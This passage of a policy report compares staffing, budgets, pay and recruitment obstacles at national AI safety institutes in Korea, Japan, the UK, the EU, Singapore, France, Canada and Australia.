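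In return, the institute depends on its host, ETRI. ETRI's *Organization* web page lists the institute alongside ETRI's own laboratories, and job applicants apply through ETRI's recruitment site. To add a permanent post, the director presumably has to persuade ETRI, whose other laboratories also want researchers. Pay also depends on ETRI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*, a reform in June 2024 effectively removed the salary cap by letting ETRI spend its technology royalties on staff, but that money belongs to ETRI, not the institute.

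A host's researchers may also have the wrong specialism. In April 2025 the institute's lead researcher on its safety framework was Taewhi Lee, a computer scientist whose interests are large-scale data processing and database queries, according to SCAI's *Taewhi LEE* (2025), a contributor's profile for a Singapore conference on AI. That background is useful for building testing software, but less relevant to finding out whether a language model can help with a biological attack. One profile can't represent a whole staff, but an institute that starts with transferred engineers should expect to spend part of its first year or two retraining them.

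### Planned and actual numbers

The science ministry's October 2024 plan was for ten ETRI staff and about 20 later recruits. It did not count secondees, which may be why CSIS treated 30 as a minimum.

A planned minimum is a fairly weak commitment. The planners did not intend the institute to stay smaller than 30, but nobody is obliged to pay for the posts. Under a ceiling of 30, the institute could employ up to 30 people and would need permission to hire another, so any vacancy would keep it below 30. A funded establishment is a list of approved posts that are already in the budget and that the director can advertise straight away. An institute with 25 people would miss a minimum of 30, comply with a ceiling of 30, and have five vacancies under a funded establishment of 30.

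Asia Business Daily reported that the October plan had no budget for the 20 recruits, so the plan is best read as a statement of intent.

The institute began slightly behind this plan, with eight ETRI staff instead of ten. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported on the opening day that the number would rise to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. Adding ten people in about two months would have required more transfers from ETRI or a recruitment round already well advanced. There is no published count from that January to show whether the institute reached 18.

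| Date | Number | Who the figure covers | In post or planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 10, then about 20 more | ETRI staff and recruits, without secondees | planned | Asia Business Daily |
| November 2024 | 8 | staff on loan from ETRI | in post | Asia Business Daily |
| January 2025 | 18 | staff | planned | Asia Business Daily |
| no date | about 30 | staff | planned | Asia Business Daily |
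| January 2026 | about 30 | the institute's researchers at a workshop | attended | Korea AI Safety Institute |
| September 2026 | 7, of whom 6 technical | the evaluation section only | in post | Kim Dong-won |

The evidence that the institute reached 30 is indirect. In January 2026 the US State Department held a four-day workshop at the Pangyo offices on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) reports that about 30 of the institute's researchers took part. The English version calls them "participants", so the group may have included support staff. It may also have included secondees, who were not part of the planned 30. Some employees probably missed the workshop, though.

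If the institute had about 30 people by then, it had added one or two a month since it opened, about as fast as the EU's safety unit. It would have roughly met its plan, because the government had set no public deadline for reaching 30.

The first eight staff all came from ETRI. If the institute followed the October plan, people transferred from ETRI would now make up about a third of the 30, but neither the institute nor the ministry has published a breakdown. Job titles don't show who transferred, because people ETRI hired for the institute are also affiliated with ETRI.

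### Six people to test models

The most precise recent figures come from Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, who obtained them from the ministry and the institute. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported them on 28 September in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, an article for the news site ZDNet Korea. Six people in the evaluation section test whether models could assist cyberattacks or supply dangerous biological information, and whether users can get round the models' safeguards.

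The article compares these six with the UK institute's technical staff of more than 100, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The British figure covers the whole institute, while the Korean one covers a single section. The Korea AI Safety Institute's organisation chart, *Organization*, also shows a support team and two other sections, one for policy and international work and one for fundamental research on AI and its safety. Some of the people in that research section would surely count as technical staff in London. But even if all 30 or so people at the Korean institute were technical, it would have less than a third as many technical staff as the UK institute.

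The six may not spend all their time on tests either. On the chart, an "AI Safety Framework Section" handles evaluation, but it also identifies and classifies risks, develops the safety framework and sets up testing infrastructure. If Lee's figures are for this section, its seven people cover all four tasks.

Lee puts the American staff at 34, with a plan to reach 80. A staff of 34 is within the range that the American centre's budget would allow, but NIST also requested 34 new posts for 2027, so the requested posts may have been mistaken for existing staff.

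The Korean institute's 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won. In the same set of figures, the UK institute has 121.6 billion, nearly 14 times as much. With about 30 staff in Korea and 200 in the UK, that is roughly 300 million won per person in Korea and 600 million in the UK, including the cost of computing and research grants.

More staff alone would not let the institute run every test it wants. It has five servers with specialised AI chips, two of them rented from a private cloud company. Lee's office considers this too little to properly test models with trillions of parameters or models that run without safeguards. A seventh or eighth tester could do more work on models that developers host, but might have to wait for a server to test models that the institute must run itself.

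### Criticism of the institute's size

Complaints about the number of staff began on the day the institute opened. In its report on the ceremony, Asia Business Daily said the institute had too few people for both international cooperation and thorough work on AI safety, and linked the shortage to the decision to make the institute part of ETRI. It compared the eight staff with about 130 at the UK institute, where salaries reportedly reached 200 million won a year.

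Comparing an institute on its first day with one that had been hiring for more than a year is somewhat unfair, but Korea's eight staff already had a long list of duties. Korea had promised to sign agreements with five other countries and belonged to the new international network. It had also agreed to study with Japan and Singapore why models answer the same question differently in different languages, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). At home, the institute was to evaluate deepfake risks in 2025 and coordinate a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies, including Naver and Kakao.

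The director, Kim Myung-joo, was previously an information security professor at Seoul Women's University. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens* does not record a direct answer from him about staffing. He told reporters that the institute would be a partner for companies, not a regulator, and that each consortium member had explained what it could contribute. According to the article, the partners planned to work together on safety frameworks, policy research and technical cooperation. This could give the institute access to more expertise, but a memorandum of understanding does not provide staff.

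When Lee released the figures in September 2026, Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea that the UK was ahead of everyone in evaluation technology and that Korea was strengthening its capacity to catch up. Two months later, in Kim Dong-won's interview (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, he said that the institute could not carry out every safety evaluation itself. He proposed that specialist companies test particular fields while the institute helps them reach an international standard. He pointed out that testing whether a model helps someone make dangerous chemicals requires quite different experts from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted.

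He is right that six people can't cover all these subjects, and a team several times larger would struggle too. But Korea would first need companies able to do the work, and the institute would need enough skilled staff to judge their results. Park Ji-hwan, who runs a company that trains AI reliability specialists, told ZDNet Korea that the country has no programme with a proper curriculum for them. Park would benefit if the government funded one, but his complaint fits the director's call to train more evaluators.

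Meanwhile the institute has taken on more work. By November 2026 it had evaluated models from a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, helped to assess AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly used them, and studied the safety of AI agents with a research body in Singapore. It plans to open a website for reports of harm from AI, perhaps early in 2027. Eighty volunteers from the public have begun reporting errors and risks. They may find problems that the staff would miss, but the institute has to check their reports.

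The institute has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, which Korean companies could share. The case for such a facility is strong after the UK institute's agents acted against real organisations in July 2026. But running it would require security engineers, and a small institute is especially unlikely to have any to spare.

### Would legal independence help?

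In September 2026 the institute was still attached to ETRI. Lee argued that this makes it harder for the institute to recruit specialists and evaluate models independently. He wants to amend the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and control over its own appointments.

The Act took effect in January 2026, and members of the Assembly proposed nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) describes bills on subjects from AI agents to the labelling of AI-generated content, but none that would change the institute's status or size. One bill would let the government designate and manage high-risk models. If it passes, someone will have to assess which models are dangerous enough to designate, and the institute is an obvious candidate.

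Lee's argument about independent evaluation has some merit, because ETRI has its own AI laboratories and the institute could one day have to evaluate its host's work. A separate legal status would remove that conflict, but the institute would still rely on government money.

It is less certain that independence would help the institute recruit. With its own budget and posts, it could hire without competing against ETRI's laboratories. But it would also have to run its own payroll, purchasing and personnel department, a heavy burden for an organisation of about 30, and it could lose the right to borrow ETRI's researchers. If the new law put its staff on civil service pay, it might recruit no better than the ministry's unit that filled seven of 26 posts. Independence would help most if the law also funded more posts and let the institute set salaries.

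There is no sign yet of funding for a much larger institute. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported in October that the science ministry planned to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, compared with more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure. The planned safety and trust spending is over three times the institute's present budget, but it also has to pay for the ministry's other safety work.

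## Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and Australia: small teams that rely on other bodies

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had about 30 staff in the spring of 2026, roughly as many as Korea's. Both institutes depend on a host body, but Japan's count includes people who spend part of the week in another job. National research institutes and private contractors do much of J-AISI's technical work. Singapore, France and Canada also rely on researchers outside a central government team, so the choice of partners matters at least as much as the size of the institute.

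### Japan's staff and its plans for growth

J-AISI's host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. People who join the institute become IPA employees. J-AISI's recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), listed 35 staff in late December 2025, 20 of them full-time. Three months later, J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) put the number at about 30. The following week, a draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), gave 31.

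| Date | Number | Who the figure covers | In post or planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 35 | all staff, including 20 full-time | in post | J-AISI |
| March 2026 | about 30 | full-time and part-time staff | in post | J-AISI |
| April 2026 | 31 | staff, including people with posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN | in post | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| by March 2027 | 60 | staff | planned | Japan's Cabinet Office |
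| by March 2029 | 100 | staff | planned | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| no date | 200 | staff | prime minister's goal | Japan's Cabinet Office |

The three counts are close, so the institute's size probably changed little over the winter. They may differ because some people left or because the compilers counted part-time staff differently.

None of the documents gives the number of people who hold another post. The closest figure is the 15 who were not full-time in December, though some of them may have worked short hours without holding another post. The guide describes part-time secondments of two or three days a week. If all 15 worked on those terms, the institute had the equivalent of 27 or 28 full-time staff.

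The director, Akiko Murakami, is herself part-time, as she is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. She used to research AI at IBM. One of her deputies, Kenji Hiramoto, also ran a centre at IPA. Of the three executives in the December guide, only Suguru Nishimura, a former communications ministry official, worked solely for the institute.

In December the institute divided its staff among seven teams, with an average of five people each, fewer than three of them full-time. The teams covered strategy, guidelines, technology, practical uses of AI, security, international work and standards. Teams that small must have spent a lot of time just coordinating with each other. By July 2026 the institute had only three teams, according to a presentation by J-AISI (2026), covering strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security.

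Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, called for an immediate increase in AI safety staff to about twice the current number. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported the increase on 12 December, based on a draft. Four days before the cabinet adopted the plan, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party had also asked for the staff to be doubled, from 30 to 60.

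On the day the committee made its request, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi went much further and told ministers to aim for 200 people, on a par with the UK. But the UK figure includes policy and operations staff, so Japan could reach 200 and still have far fewer people able to test a model. The Cabinet Office's comparison of the two institutes gives the UK a target of 300, while its roadmap for Japan stops at 100, half of what the prime minister asked for.

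The foreign staffing figures in these documents may be out of date. In March, J-AISI put the American centre and the EU's AI Office at about 60 staff each, although the AI Office had passed 125 the previous autumn. In April, the Cabinet Office put the American centre at about 30 staff, with a target of 80, and noted that this information was from 2024. The Korean politician Lee Jeong-heon also gave a target of 80, so his figure may come from the same 2024 information.

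### Where the next thirty people would come from

The Cabinet Office wants ministries to lend 13 officials for one or two years each. It began asking them in February 2026 and hoped to have everyone in place by about July. Thirteen people would be nearly half of the increase from 30 to 60, but few of them would test models:

- Five would work on safety guidelines, data quality and certification, for fields such as healthcare, robotics and finance.
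- Three would run the organisation, including its budget, contracts and personnel.
- Three would work on AI security and national security.
- One would deal with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use AI, including improper uses.

These jobs are necessary and suit officials, and having officials do them would free technical staff from paperwork. But the loans are short. Anyone who arrived in the summer of 2026 would be gone by the summer of 2028, so the institute would have to replace all 13 before the deadline for reaching 100.

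The institute is looking mainly for researchers and AI engineers to fill the other posts. In March 2026 its host, IPA, created a special category of job for them under its *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構特定任期付職員（AIセーフティ・インスティテュート専門職）に関する規程* (2026). Specialists can earn between 9 million and 20.55 million yen a year, on terms of up to five years and without a retirement allowance. At the Cabinet Office's rate of 200 yen to the pound, the top salary is about £103,000, compared with £145,000 at the UK institute. IPA's president can set pay outside this scale in special cases. The category is for senior people who will also manage others, so it may not help recruit junior engineers.

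The institute's annual report, published four weeks after the rule took effect, listed restrictions on the treatment of civil servants among its recruitment problems, alongside the general shortage of AI specialists. The report covers the previous year, so it can't show whether the new pay scale has helped.

Companies can also lend staff. IPA pays the company, and full-time secondees return there one day a month to report and to learn what the company needs. According to the guide, lenders will also receive up-to-date information, within the limits of confidentiality. These terms make lending attractive and cause little trouble while the institute mostly writes guidelines. They would probably need tightening if the institute began testing unreleased models, because an AI company's employee could then see a competitor's product. The guide's conflict rules deal mainly with procurement, barring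 a company from bidding for a project that its secondee works on.

The government allocated 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute in the supplementary budget for fiscal year 2025, compared with 380 million yen the year before. The party committee also asked for a stable annual grant, presumably because a supplementary budget is a poor basis for permanent posts. It wanted the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute, which would require a change in the law.

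### Who does the technical work in Japan

Japan's government has been unusually frank about its AI safety institute's limits. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the staff and resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out its own evaluations. It was not checking models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions, and as a result had produced only guidance for companies. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a January document from the economy ministry (METI), also calls the institute's staffing and budget weak. Both documents argue for expansion, which may have sharpened their wording, but the Cabinet Office supports its assessment with examples.

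The National Institute of Informatics created a dataset for making the answers of Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also published a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful information, which the electronics company NEC and others built under contract. This tool appears to be the testing software that the institute's annual report lists among its achievements for September 2025. Anyone judging the institute by its publications would overestimate the number of engineers who work there.

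The informatics institute is one of five partners, along with RIKEN, IPA itself, and the national institutes for communications technology and industrial science. Together they know a great deal about AI safety, but J-AISI cannot tell them what to work on. The Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI had not become their "command post" and only used their results. During consultations in March 2026, participants asked the government to preserve the partners' varied research and to provide a regular forum where they could speak openly.

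Private companies will do much of the work funded by the new budget. METI plans to pay contractors, through IPA, to study the security of AI agents, write test questions and build evaluation programs. Contractors can start sooner than new employees, but, as in Korea, the institute needs skilled staff to judge the results, and it has trouble hiring them.

The new plan is far more ambitious than the one from 2024, which included no research and development by the institute itself. Over about three years, the institute is to build a place to run tests and then assess whether models can help to make chemical or biological weapons, create deepfakes or infringe copyright. The government repeated the ambition in July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) calls for the institute to evaluate frontier models that could threaten national security, including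 their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It includes a promise to recruit more people with technical expertise, but the passage on the institute doesn't set a number.

Testing new models also depends on access to them. In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing information about evaluations and developing tools and benchmarks. The Cabinet Office wants to go further and evaluate new products from companies that sign such agreements. The party committee wanted developers around the world to ask Japan for an evaluation before release, but the institute had little to offer them because it could not yet run its own evaluations.

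### Singapore: a university centre as the national institute

In May 2024, Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute, according to Murakami (2026) in *JAI-Trust*. The centre could put university researchers to work on safety straight away.

A headcount is harder to interpret at a university than at an agency. A professor may supervise one safety project among several, and a doctoral student may work full-time on a test without being an employee. Some of the centre's researchers may also work on subjects unrelated to its national role.

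Singapore's institute has played a visible part in the international network's joint tests. Its website carries the detailed reports of the exercises on how models behave in different languages and on AI agents, both from 2025. The university centre shares the work with a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which hosts the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge. Participants in the challenge try to get round models' safeguards. J-AISI took Japanese security companies to the January 2026 round to learn from it.

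### France, Canada and Australia

France chose to coordinate laboratories it already had. CSIS reported that the national metrology laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria announced a joint programme in May 2024 to develop tests for general-purpose models. INESIA, the French counterpart of a safety institute, followed in early 2025. It links LNE and Inria with other state bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, but has no laboratory of its own, so the people who would run a French evaluation work for its members. Counting only INESIA's coordinators would leave out all the testers, but counting everyone at the member organisations would give a total far too large to be useful.

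Canada's institute, which dates from November 2024, combines a small government office with research grants that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, awards to outside scientists. It has also helped to pay for research abroad. In July 2025 the Canadian and British institutes announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about 3 billion yen (£15 million) for research on keeping AI systems in line with human values. Grants can support far more researchers than a small office could employ, but they are much less useful for testing a new model at short notice, because the researchers have their own projects and don't work for the government.

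Japan's Cabinet Office groups Canada with Singapore and Korea as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community. This is a reasonable description of their policies, but the three countries staff their institutes quite differently. Korea employs testers through its institute's host body, Singapore uses a university's researchers, and Canada pays for projects elsewhere.

Australia was the last of these countries to set up an institute. In October 2024 CSIS listed it with Kenya as a network member that had not yet said whether it would have one. The government announced the institute in November 2025, the date Murakami gives for it, and it opened in 2026. A newcomer can save some engineering work by starting with free software, as Japan did when it designed its own tool to run tests through existing programs such as the UK's Inspect. Australia will still have to employ people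 who can interpret the results or find them in other organisations.

### What each arrangement can test alone

Suppose an AI company offers a government one week with an unreleased model. A core team with secondees, like Japan's or Korea's, can start at once if it has its own testing software. The team can send the model thousands of questions in the national language, check the answers for dangerous or false information, and try common ways to bypass the safeguards. It would probably have to borrow specialists for a biology test or a realistic cyberattack, and a week leaves little time for a new secondee to learn the test.

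J-AISI describes itself as a "virtual organisation" whose members follow different rules for handling information, under several layers of governance. This is another difficulty for Japan's core team, because a developer would want to know exactly who could see its model. The Cabinet Office intends to use Japan's security clearance system to protect sensitive information, which should help, but every borrowed expert will then need a clearance.

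A university centre like Singapore's is better placed to invent new tests. It can also examine open-weight models without a company's permission, because anyone can download them, and in as much depth as its computers allow. It is much less suited to tests that depend on secret information about weapons or state hackers, because academics expect to publish their results and many research groups include people who could not get a security clearance. To run those tests, the centre would need a security agency to supply the knowledge and probably the premises.

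A coordinator cannot run even the simple test with its own staff, but it can draw on a wider range of skills than either of the others. In France these include measurement, computer science and cyber defence. This arrangement works well for a six-month study. If INESIA had only one week, it would first have to persuade a member to release people from other work, and the company would have to accept that member's confidentiality rules. France could avoid much of the delay by agreeing in advance which laboratory handles which kind of test and paying each one to keep a few people available.

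## Why machine-learning researchers are hard to recruit into government

In October 2023 Ian Hogarth reported that the hardest task for the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Politicians and officials in the EU, the United States and Japan have since described similar trouble. Pay is the largest obstacle for anyone who could work at a frontier AI company. But it doesn't explain well why the UK has hired faster than the EU, because the gap between UK and EU salaries is much smaller after tax. Slow selection, nationality rules and the location of the jobs probably explain more of the difference in hiring speed.

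### Public salaries and company packages

The UK's AI Security Institute pays most technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives five pay levels within this range, and a job listing from Effective Altruism gives the same range for researchers and engineers.

Each salary consists of a base and a technical allowance. At the top level, the allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base of £74,605. The institute therefore pays well by the standards of public research. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a security research post. Even the lowest salary on the AI Security Institute's scale is more than a quarter above the top of that range.

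The allowance does much less to close the gap with AI companies. According to Transformer, technical workers at the top companies can easily earn packages of at least $1 million, and in some cases hundreds of millions. A $1 million package is about five times the UK maximum. Part of the pay is usually company shares, which may be hard to sell and can lose value, but in recent years have mostly made their holders richer.

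This gap mainly affects people who could help build the most advanced models. A virologist or a government security specialist is much less likely to have a million-dollar offer. An institute can therefore have plenty of good applicants for its biology posts and hardly any for its machine-learning posts, even if the pay is the same.

| Employer | Annual pay | In US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
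| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 | $87,000 to $195,000 | AI Security Institute |
| Alan Turing Institute, security research post | £45,505 to £51,465 | $61,000 to $69,000 | The Alan Turing Institute |
| EU AI Office, posts advertised in 2025 | not given in euros | $55,000 to $120,000, with low tax | Transformer |
| Japan's institute, senior specialists | 9 to 20.55 million yen | $61,000 to $138,000 | IPA |
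| Top AI companies, technical staff | not given | often $1 million or more, including shares | Transformer |

The $75,000 gap between the top British and EU salaries in this table is much smaller after tax. EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, and Transformer describes their tax obligations as minimal. Someone in London on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 (roughly $119,000) after income tax and national insurance. The best-paid posts at the EU's AI Office start from about $120,000 before tax and lose less to tax.

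Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the EU's salaries would be considered good in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI experts earn. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave managers little room to offer more to a particular candidate. The UK's allowance gives its institute more flexibility, since two people on the same base salary can receive very different amounts.

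American agencies have had a similar problem for years. Raff (2018), in *Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government*, compared the average pay of a data scientist, $120,931, with the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. The average matched the fifth of ten steps in the highest grade. To pay a newcomer that much, an agency would have had to offer a senior grade, with no prospect of promotion and little chance of a pay rise. Agencies could apply for exemptions, but Raff thought the process was too demanding for wide use.

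The salaries in that comparison are out of date, but the scale still has a ceiling, which in 2025 was $195,200, almost exactly the UK institute's maximum. So the pay limit can hardly be the main reason the American centre has remained so much smaller than the British institute. The lack of money for new posts explains the difference better.

### Pay rules can bind before the budget does

The UK institute mostly doesn't need a larger budget to recruit researchers. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, their salaries would cost £14.5 million a year, or 22% of the institute's £66 million budget. The government also pays 28.97% of each person's base salary, but not of their allowance, into a pension. This would add about £2.2 million, bringing the total to £16.7 million, or 25% of the budget.

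The institute could in principle double all of these salaries. At £290,000 each, 100 people would cost £29 million before pensions, or 44% of the budget, leaving less for computing, grants and other staff. However, the pay scale prevents the institute from making such offers.

However, the institute couldn't match the companies' pay even if it were free to set its own salaries. A package of $1 million is about £744,000, so 100 of them would cost £74 million, more than the institute's budget. A higher pay ceiling would be most useful for a few posts. Ten people on £400,000 would cost £2.6 million more than ten on £145,000, which the institute could afford. But it would have to explain to its other staff why ten colleagues earn nearly three times as much, and ministers would have to defend the salaries in public.

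Korea has already tried removing the limit. A reform on 26 June 2024 let public research institutes pay staff from their technology royalties. ETRI, which hosts Korea's safety institute, stood to gain most. It had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years, according to Asia Business Daily.

The next day, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, named Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at the internet company Naver, as a candidate for the safety institute's first director. To hire such people, a public institute would have to match company salaries. Naver's chief executive had received 600 million won the year before, excluding bonuses, twice the salary of one of the best-paid heads of a public research institute.

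The job went to Kim Myung-joo, a university professor. This doesn't prove that the reform failed, because Ha may not have wanted the job or ETRI may have preferred Kim. But removing the rule that limited pay could do little alone, because the safety institute's budget still limits what it can pay. Salaries of 300 million won for 30 people would cost 9 billion won, slightly more than its whole 2026 budget of 8.9 billion. ETRI could make up the difference from its royalties, but its other laboratories have a claim on them too.

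### How long candidates have to wait

The European Commission takes several months to select someone. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. Low pay makes the delay more damaging. A researcher may accept less money for the sake of public service, but is less likely to turn down a well-paid job for the chance of a worse-paid one months later.

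Applicants who met the September 2026 deadline for the European Commission's call for about 40 contract agents will wait almost four months for the earliest posts and more than 15 months for the last. They also have to register in a separate EU database. The Commission's list of people who have already shown interest could save time later, but the best candidates are the least likely to still be available.

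The UK institute reviews applications as they arrive. Its procedure isn't particularly short, since applicants for the programme manager's job go through a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews. But they are applying for one vacancy with a particular team, which can start on an application the week it comes in. Exemptions from open competition have also helped the institute hire some specialists faster.

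The Taskforce recruited quickly in its first months, when it needed only a small group and could find people partly through personal contacts. Hogarth wrote that AI researchers had told people they knew to join, and that others had used their goodwill with company leaders to support it. An organisation that has to treat hundreds of applicants equally can't rely on personal contacts for long.

A public employer has to vet candidates carefully, especially if they'll handle dangerous information, so neither government can avoid some delay. But the Commission could reduce the damage by telling strong candidates early that they will get an offer, and when.

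### Nationality and security clearance

Everyone the Commission hires must be an EU citizen. This excludes Americans, Indians and Chinese, who make up much of the world's supply of machine-learning researchers, and since Brexit it has excluded most Britons. Candidates for the posts in the 2026 call also had to have completed any compulsory military service.

Transformer also reported pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, which it said slowed hiring and shrank the pool of candidates. Baneth doubted that there was a fixed requirement and thought it more likely that politicians wanted staff with varied perspectives. That makes sense for an institution that people in every member state have to trust, but in a team of 38 it could mean passing over the best available specialist because the unit already has several people from the same country.

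The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Its rules are stricter for policy and operations staff, who must be Commonwealth citizens, have settled status or meet one of the civil service's other conditions. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American.

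The UK institute and the EU's AI Office compete for European specialists, but the UK institute can also recruit from the rest of the world. It can hire Italian or Danish researchers as easily as British ones. The AI Office can't hire a British researcher who has no EU passport.

Security clearance partly offsets this advantage. According to the institute's careers page, the first two levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires at least ten. The programme manager notice makes the job conditional on the second level, Security Check, and specifies five years of residence instead of the usual two.

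Not every post needs vetting, so the institute could hire a researcher straight from San Francisco to work on methods that it intends to publish. The same person might have to wait years to work on classified cyber tests, because the institute will sponsor people for clearance but sponsorship doesn't exempt them from the residence rules. Foreign recruits are therefore more useful in research that is open anyway than in the national security work that an outside laboratory couldn't do.

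These restrictions make it hardest to fill posts that require high clearance but offer ordinary public pay. The Turing Institute's security post required candidates to be eligible for Developed Vetting and offered a two-year contract at no more than £51,465. A machine-learning specialist who has lived in Britain for ten years and can pass that vetting could earn far more at the AI Security Institute, and more still at a company.

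### Brussels and the small European pool

Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that there were very few AI specialists with European nationality. Pal said many of those in demand had moved to the United States for higher pay. Others preferred to live in places with a large AI industry, such as London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam and Barcelona, whereas the Commission's posts are in Brussels.

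Two of those five cities are in England. A German researcher who lives in London can join the UK institute without moving, but has to change countries to join the AI Office. The move may also mean a new school for the children and a new job for a partner, who might not speak French or Dutch.

Each obstacle shrinks the pool of recruits left by the others. Suppose 1,000 EU citizens had the skills that the safety unit needs. If a quarter of them would live in Brussels, a fifth of those would accept the salary, and half of those would wait out the selection process, the Commission would have 25 possible recruits. If nobody gave up during selection, it would have 50 without any increase in pay. These proportions are invented, but they show how fixing one obstacle can help a good deal even when the others remain.

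The UK institute has tried to make location less of a problem. It announced an office in San Francisco in 2024, and staff in Britain may be able to use government offices in six other cities, from Edinburgh to Bristol. The job advertised in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* required only part of the week in London. The Commission could allow something similar for people who write tests, since the models they evaluate usually run on a developer's computers. This would be harder for investigators who need to work with lawyers on confidential evidence.

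### Conflicts of interest

The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them, and many own shares in those companies. An institute can't let someone evaluate a model if they would profit from its success. It can ask them to sell the shares or avoid work on that company. Avoiding that work is often impractical, because only a few companies make the most advanced models, and one of them may account for a large part of a team's work.

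Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined the Taskforce. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 investors thought it could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Star. A £100,000 stake that grew at the same rate would have reached £22.5 million. The true figure would be lower because companies issue new shares as they grow, but the sale could still have cost him far more than any difference in salary. Hogarth called it an "expensive" choice but the right one, and said it hadn't been a trivial decision because he had a mortgage.

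Hogarth was an investor with other sources of income, but an engineer whose savings are mostly in one company's shares could forgo enough money to buy a house by selling early. A government could reduce this loss by letting people put their shares in a trust they don't control. But they would still know what the trust held, so it would remove only part of the conflict of interest.

People can also face a conflict of interest when they leave. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the Bletchley summit, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. In September 2026 he resigned from ARIA after taking a job at Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reported that the safeguards for holding both roles had lasted five days, and that MPs wanted to know how the arrangement had been approved. According to Times Higher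 Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary select committee felt that questions remained even after he resigned.

The AI Security Institute's researchers could face the same suspicion as Clifford, who wasn't on its staff, because someone who hopes to work at a company has a reason not to embarrass it. The British civil service can delay or restrict a former official's next job, and conflict-of-interest rules also apply to the Commission's new posts.

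Stricter rules would protect an institute's reputation but make recruitment harder. Only a handful of employers use the skills of a specialist in frontier models, and most of them are companies that the institute tests. A year's ban on joining those companies would leave the specialist with few options, whereas a tax official barred from working for a bank would still have many. It would also be a lot to ask of someone who planned to stay in government for only two years. A better compromise might be to keep people off work involving a company as soon as they start talking to it about a job, though this is easier in a team of 100 than in a team of ten.

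### Keeping the people who join

The AI Security Institute's careers page still quotes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal on why they enjoy working there, but now lists them as its former chief scientist and former research director. Jade Leung has given up her full-time roles and stayed on as vice-chair. Within about three years, the institute has lost much of the full-time work of the people whose names it has used to recruit others.

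Institutes also lose staff to each other. Transformer found two people who moved from the EU's AI Office to the UK institute in 2025. It relied on public LinkedIn posts, so it may have missed others, and two moves are too few to show which employer people prefer. But if both worked in the AI Office's safety unit, which has about 40 staff, their departure matters to that unit. The UK institute gained staff who already knew how European regulators think.

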